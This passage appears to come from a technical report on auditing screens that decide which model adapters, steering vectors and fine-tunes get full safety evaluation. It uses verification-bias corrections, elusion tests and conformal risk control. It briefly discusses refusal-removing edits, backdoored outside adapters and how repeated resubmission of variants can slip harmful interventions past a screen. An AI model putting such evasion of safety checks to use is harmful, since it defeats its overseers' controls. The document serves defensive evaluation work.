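In the earlier example of 1,000 interventions, 50 of them harmful, a screen set for 95 percent sensitivity flags 689. Suppose the 689 include 48 of the harmful interventions and the other 311 include two. If the team fully evaluates only the 689, it finds 48 harmful interventions, all of them flagged, and measures sensitivity as 48 out of 48, or 100 percent. The team would also measure 100 percent if the screen had flagged only five of the 50, because it would then know of only those five.

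Medical statisticians call this *verification bias*. Doctors mostly biopsy people with abnormal scans, so they seldom learn about cancers in people with normal scans. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those biopsies find cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five find cancer. The scan seems to have caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. But those 40 patients represent all 400 with normal scans, so about 50 of the 400 probably have cancer, as do about 67 of the 100 with abnormal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57 percent.

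This correction comes from two statisticians, Begg and Greenes. For an audit, it amounts to weighting each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the team fully evaluates every flagged intervention and finds F harmful ones, and if qᵢ is the chance that unflagged intervention i had of entering the audit sample, then

estimated misses = sum of 1/qᵢ over the harmful interventions in the audit

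estimated sensitivity = F / (F + estimated misses)

Suppose the team audits 60 of its 311 unflagged interventions, chosen at random. Each one stands for 311/60, or 5.2, interventions.

| Harmful interventions in the audit | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 31% | 5.2 | 90% |
| 2 | 4% | 10.4 | 82% |

The true sensitivity is 96 percent, but no audit of this size can produce that exact estimate. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published research. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent, but a single false negative would have lowered it to 70 percent. When they simulated screening 5,000 people and verifying a tenth of them, the AUROC was about as precise as one from a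 fully verified study of 100 people. A team should therefore report the highest miss rate that its audit can't rule out, as well as the estimate.

The chances of selection can differ. Harmful interventions are more likely to be just below the cut-off, so the team could audit half of the 100 highest-scoring unflagged interventions and a tenth of the other 211. A miss from the first group would count as two and a miss from the second as ten. But every unflagged intervention needs a known, nonzero chance of selection. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that estimates become biased when doctors also refer patients for reasons other than the test result. If an engineer thinks an adapter's training data look odd, the team should test the adapter but leave the result out of the estimate unless the random draw also picked it.

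A cascade with several stages needs a more detailed correction for verification bias. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three screening tests. A team could similarly estimate the harmful share separately for interventions that only the static predictor cleared and for those that also passed a short behavioural test.

### The elusion test

Lawyers face the same problem when one side in a lawsuit uses software to pick the relevant documents from a huge collection and the other side wants to know which ones it missed. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines *elusion* as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, which is the same as the false omission rate. In an elusion test, people read a random sample of the discarded documents. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case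 about a neck-worn cooling fan in which an order required the plaintiff to run an elusion test after a bitter dispute over missing emails.

Lawyers can draw much larger samples than a safety team can. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* recommends reading 6,000 of the documents that a keyword search excluded, or 1,200 of those excluded by metadata, but it warns that when relevant documents are extremely rare, even the largest practical sample may be too small. The safety team in the example has only 311 unflagged interventions to sample from.

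Safety teams could also borrow two other practices from legal document review. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded documents can overstate how much a review found, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already judged. A safety team would do this by repeating the full evaluation on some of the flagged interventions it had cleared. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the people who judge the sample must be independent of the process under test, and builds blind assessment into the review. A safety team can mix audited interventions with flagged ones so that the people reading the answers don't know which are which.

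### How many clean audits a bound takes

If a share r of a large pool of interventions is harmful, the chance that n chosen at random are all harmless is (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out a false omission rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the team needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 audits that find no harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gets the same number for prompts, where 299 harmless answers in a row rule out a 1 percent rate of harmful ones.

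A small pool needs fewer, because each audit leaves fewer places for a harmful intervention to be. In a pool of 311, a rate above 1 percent means at least four harmful interventions. The chance that 164 audits miss all four is

(147 × 146 × 145 × 144) / (311 × 310 × 309 × 308) = 0.049

With 163 audits, the chance is just over 5 percent, so 164 is the minimum. The 164 audits and the 689 flagged interventions require 853 full evaluations in total, which reduces the saving from 311 evaluations to 147.

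The audit may also find a harmful intervention even when the false omission rate is below the 1 percent limit. If two of the 311 interventions are harmful, the rate is 0.6 percent, but auditing 164 of them would find at least one of the two 78 percent of the time. The team can expect to prove the limit only if its screen's false omission rate is far below 1 percent.

The size of the programme makes a big difference. The table below uses the same screen and the same 1 percent limit.

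| Interventions | Flagged | Unflagged | Clean audits needed | Full evaluations avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 31 | 30 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 689 | 311 | 164 | 147 |
| 10,000 | 6,890 | 3,110 | 277 | 2,833 |

A small programme can't have both a tight bound and large savings. A looser bound would need fewer audits. In the pool of 311, 108 clean audits would rule out a rate above 2 percent, and 52 would rule out a rate above 5 percent. But the base rate in this example is 5 percent, so 52 clean audits would show only that the screen is no worse than releasing interventions at random.

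Alternatively, a team could pool its audits over time. If it screens 1,000 interventions a month and audits 25 of the unflagged ones, it will have 300 audits after a year. The bound then describes the year's average, if the screen and the mix of interventions stayed the same. The team also doesn't get the bound until the first month's releases have been in use for almost a year.

Teams also have to decide in advance what they will do when an audit finds a miss. With one miss, the same 1 percent bound takes 473 audits instead of 299. Lewis and colleagues report that document reviewers often adjust the screen a little and draw a new sample instead, repeating this until a sample contains no misses. They explain that this biases the result because the process ends as soon as a lucky sample appears. For example, a screen with a false omission rate of 2 percent has a 13 percent chance of showing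 no misses in a sample of 100. If the adjustments don't improve the screen, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one of five such samples will contain no misses.

### Setting the cut-off from known harmful cases

An audit measures a screen after the team has chosen its cut-off. *Conformal risk control* is a general form of the earlier method that used the lowest score among known harmful cases, and it chooses the cut-off so that the average loss stays below a limit. To use the method, which comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, a team needs scores for n interventions that it already knows are harmful. Let Lᵢ(t) be 1 if a cut-off of t would miss intervention i, and 0 if it would flag it. The team uses the highest cut-off that satisfies

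(L₁(t) + L₂(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the acceptable average miss rate and B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 for a miss. Adding B counts the next, unseen harmful intervention as a miss.

For a 5 percent limit, the formula again gives a minimum of 19 known cases if the cut-off misses none of them. The minimum rises to 39 if the cut-off misses one case and to 59 if it misses two.

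The 5 percent is an average over possible sets of calibration cases, so a particular team's miss rate may be higher. If the team sets the cut-off at the lowest of 19 scores, there is a 38 percent chance (0.95¹⁹) that the screen's true miss rate is above 5 percent. To be 95 percent confident that sensitivity is at least 95 percent, the team needs 59 known cases and a cut-off that misses none of them, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

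The loss can be a matter of degree instead of a yes or no. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit the share of a polyp's pixels that image software overlooked. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10 percent, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87 percent. A safety team could likewise give each miss a severity between 0 and 1. With 39 known cases and a 5 percent limit, the severities of the missed cases may add up to at most 1, so the cut-off could miss one case with a severity of 1 or five with a severity of 0.2.

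The guarantee requires a loss that never rises when the screen becomes stricter. The miss rate meets this condition, but the false omission rate doesn't. If a stricter cut-off reduces the releases from 200, four of them harmful, to 100, three of them harmful, the false omission rate rises from 2 to 3 percent. For such a loss, the guarantee can fail badly. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to some of these losses, but calibrating on the miss rate is simpler.

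Finding the calibration cases is harder than doing the calculation. They have to come from interventions that the team evaluated regardless of their scores. The 48 harmful interventions that the screen flagged all scored above the old cut-off, so using them would bring back verification bias. At a base rate of 5 percent, finding 19 harmful cases takes about 380 full evaluations and finding 59 takes about 1,180. A team that already tests every intervention does this work anyway, but screening saves it nothing until it has enough cases.

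Collecting even more known cases can reduce the number of full evaluations needed later. A cut-off set at the lowest of 59 scores is usually much lower than it needs to be. In the example, it would typically lead to about 865 full evaluations per 1,000 interventions, compared with 689 if the team knew the distribution of scores exactly. With 181 known cases, the cut-off may miss four of them at the same level of confidence, and the typical number of full evaluations drops to about 785. Lewis and colleagues found a similar pattern in document review. For one category of documents, the worst-case cost with the smallest valid sample was 14 times that with a sample about twice as large.

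### When new changes differ from old ones

All these guarantees assume that the next harmful intervention comes from the same source as the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a limit for when it doesn't:

average loss ≤ α + B × (TV₁ + TV₂ + … + TVₙ)

TVᵢ is the total variation distance between the source of calibration case i and the source of the new case, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two sources. The limit on the miss rate includes the sum of these distances, so even small ones can make it uninformative. If each of 19 calibration cases has a distance of only 0.05 from the new one, the limit is 0.05 + 19 × 0.05 = 1. The real miss rate might be much lower, but a limit of 1 doesn't rule out the screen missing everything.

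New intervention methods are the clearest way the assumption could fail. After the DPO-trained classifier reversed its ranking on steering-derived adapters, Paul suggested adding an anomaly detector for unfamiliar methods. Paul's adapters changed only two kinds of attention matrix. Some edits that remove refusals change other matrices, which that classifier does not take as input.

If a team has a few cases of the newer kind, it can reweight them. Suppose its 60 known harmful interventions are 57 adapters and three steering vectors, but it expects half of next month's harmful interventions to be vectors. Vectors will be ten times as common as in the calibration set, so each gets a weight of 10, and each adapter gets a weight of 0.53. In the reweighted formula, a new intervention with weight w must satisfy

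(w₁L₁(t) + … + wₙLₙ(t) + wB) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w) ≤ α

For a new vector, the left side is 10/70, or 14 percent, even if the cut-off misses none of the known cases. No cut-off meets a 5 percent limit, so every vector gets a full evaluation. For a new adapter, the left side starts at 0.9 percent, so the cut-off can miss a few known cases and still meet the limit. Reweighting can't help with a method that has no calibration cases.

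Combining two tested interventions creates a new, untested one. Suppose an adapter and a steering vector each raise the rate of harmful answers by three percentage points. With a five-point margin, the team would correctly call each of them harmless, but together they might raise the rate by six points. Twenty released adapters and ten released vectors make 200 pairs, and a calibration set of single interventions includes none of them. Paul didn't test adapters trained on two harmful objectives at once, and says it is unknown whether their signatures in the weights would add together. For now, a team should fully evaluate the combinations it plans to use.

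When the base model changes, the same screening score may indicate a different level of risk. For example, the best statistic for detecting backdoors differed between Llama and Gemma adapters. A team can keep the training data from its known harmful fine-tunes, use it to fine-tune the new model, and evaluate the results. Some of the new fine-tunes will probably be harmless, so the team should keep data for more of them than it needs.

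Resubmission can defeat a screen even when nothing else changes. If a screen misses 5 percent of harmful interventions and a developer submits ten harmful variants, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 percent

This assumes that the ten results are independent. Variants of one adapter share most of their training data and probably get similar scores, which would lower the chance. But the chance could be much higher if a developer can see the score and keeps adjusting the adapter to improve it. The developer may mean no harm, since retraining with a new seed or slightly different data is a normal response to a failed test. The remedy is to record which variants descend from which, fully evaluate every later version once a full evaluation has found one harmful, and hide the screen's scores from developers.

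### What the full evaluation misses

The count of misses so far assumes that the full evaluation is always right, but it can easily make more mistakes than the screen. Suppose a team compares one changed model with one baseline on a test like Paul's, with 330 prompts and a baseline rate of 11.2 percent, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The test would detect a true rise of about seven percentage points 80 percent of the time, and a five-point rise only 59 percent of the time. It would miss a rise of 4.1 points, the average for Paul's inverted-helpfulness adapters, more than half the time.

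Suppose the full evaluation detects 80 percent of the interventions whose true effect is above the margin. The team would then clear and release about ten of the 48 harmful interventions that the screen flags in the example, while the screen misses only two. A larger full evaluation would therefore prevent more harm than a better screen. The audit would also miss 20 percent of the harmful interventions it checks, so the team would need 373 clean audits instead of 299 for the same bound.

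The team can make the test more sensitive without adding prompts. *SafeStart* (2026), which measures how a method for running models with less computation affects safety, gives the original and changed models the same 472 requests and counts only those on which the verdict flips. Pairing the results this way removes the variation between easy and hard prompts. In Paul's test, if 8 percent of the verdicts flipped in one direction or the other, pairing would lower the smallest rise the test could detect from about seven points to about four. Some noise remains. When *SafeStart* reran unchanged models, the rate of harmful answers shifted by up to 2.75 points, even though the models always picked the most likely next token.

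*SafeStart* also calls a change equivalent to zero only when the entire 90 percent confidence interval lies within three points of zero, so a lack of evidence does not count as evidence of no change. A safety team could similarly clear an intervention only if the top of its confidence interval is below the team's margin, and run more prompts if the result is unclear.

*Phantom Gains* (2026) shows how a test with too few prompts can mislead. In a study of models trained on their own output, a ten-prompt test showed refusals falling by ten points, which seemed to confirm earlier reports of damage. A 50-prompt test did not confirm the drop. But even the larger test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more, so the paper concludes neither that the training did damage nor that it was safe. It is good practice to report such a limit, as *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation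 Steering* also does, giving 0.10 to 0.12 points on its judge's four-point scale.

Repeated answers add less information than their number suggests. The 50-prompt test collected four answers to each prompt, but a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again. Kaur gives the standard correction for m related answers with a correlation of ρ:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

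If ρ were 0.5, the 200 answers would be worth 80 independent ones. The same correction applies to prompts written from one template.

For rare harms, a better attack helps more than a longer list of prompts. Kaur compares the chance q₁ that a test provokes harm from an unsafe model with the chance q₀ that it does so from an acceptable one. A test that provokes no harm multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀). In Kaur's example, an attack campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones divides the odds by nine if it fails. If it instead succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure would lower the odds by only a third. A team can estimate q₁ by attacking interventions it knows are harmful, and q₀ by attacking ones it has good reason to think are safe. An expert's whole campaign counts as one trial, however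 many prompts it includes, because each prompt depends on the answers to the previous ones.

False alarms in the full evaluation also inflate the number of misses an audit appears to find. If one harmless intervention in 20 fails the evaluation by chance, 164 audits will produce about eight apparent misses even if the screen made no mistakes. When an audited intervention fails, the team should repeat the evaluation with fresh prompts and count a miss only if it fails again. This will discard a few real misses, so the team should run a third, larger test when the second result is borderline.

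### A procedure for a team that wants to try it

The numbers below are for a 5 percent base rate and would change with it.

1. List the classes that always get a full evaluation. They should include interventions from a method or for a base model with no calibration cases, combinations, later versions of anything found harmful, and adapters from outside the organisation, which might contain backdoors. Anything without a score, or outside the range of cases that the predictor was built on, belongs there too. So does any change that would go to so many users that even a small chance of harm justifies the test.

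2. Fully evaluate everything else as well until the records contain at least 19 harmful interventions, or 59 for the stronger guarantee. Only then set the cut-off, using separate cases for each kind of harm. If the team screens for lost refusals and for sycophancy with a single score, it should use the lower of the two cut-offs.

3. Screen new interventions, with a mildly harmful adapter in each batch as a positive control. Fully evaluate everything the screen flags.

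4. After the screen has sorted a batch, and before releasing any of it, draw a random audit sample from the unflagged interventions. Record each one's chance of selection, hold back the chosen ones, and send them to the evaluators unlabelled. When the audit confirms a miss, look for similar interventions among earlier releases and test those too.

5. Recalibrate on a fixed schedule, adding the audited cases with their weights. The ordinary conformal guarantee covers a cut-off that the team sets once, and repeated updates give it more chances to be wrong. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses this with cut-offs that, with a chosen probability, all stay within the limit as the data accumulate. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) gives a similar guarantee when the team can label only some cases and chooses which ones within a budget.

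6. Write down in advance when to stop using the screen. A team that plans 300 audits over a year could stop at the fifth confirmed miss. With a false omission rate of 0.8 percent, as expected in the example, it would stop a good screen about one year in ten. With a rate of 3 percent, it would stop the screen about 95 percent of the time. The count can only go up, so checking it every month doesn't change these odds. A missed positive control or a single very severe miss should suspend the screen at once. While it is suspended, every intervention gets a full evaluation, and the results become the calibration cases for the next version.

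Many teams will be unable to complete the second step. A team that makes 100 interventions for each base model will find about five harmful ones before it moves to the next model, so it will never have the 19 it needs. It should keep testing every intervention and use the scores only to decide which to test first.
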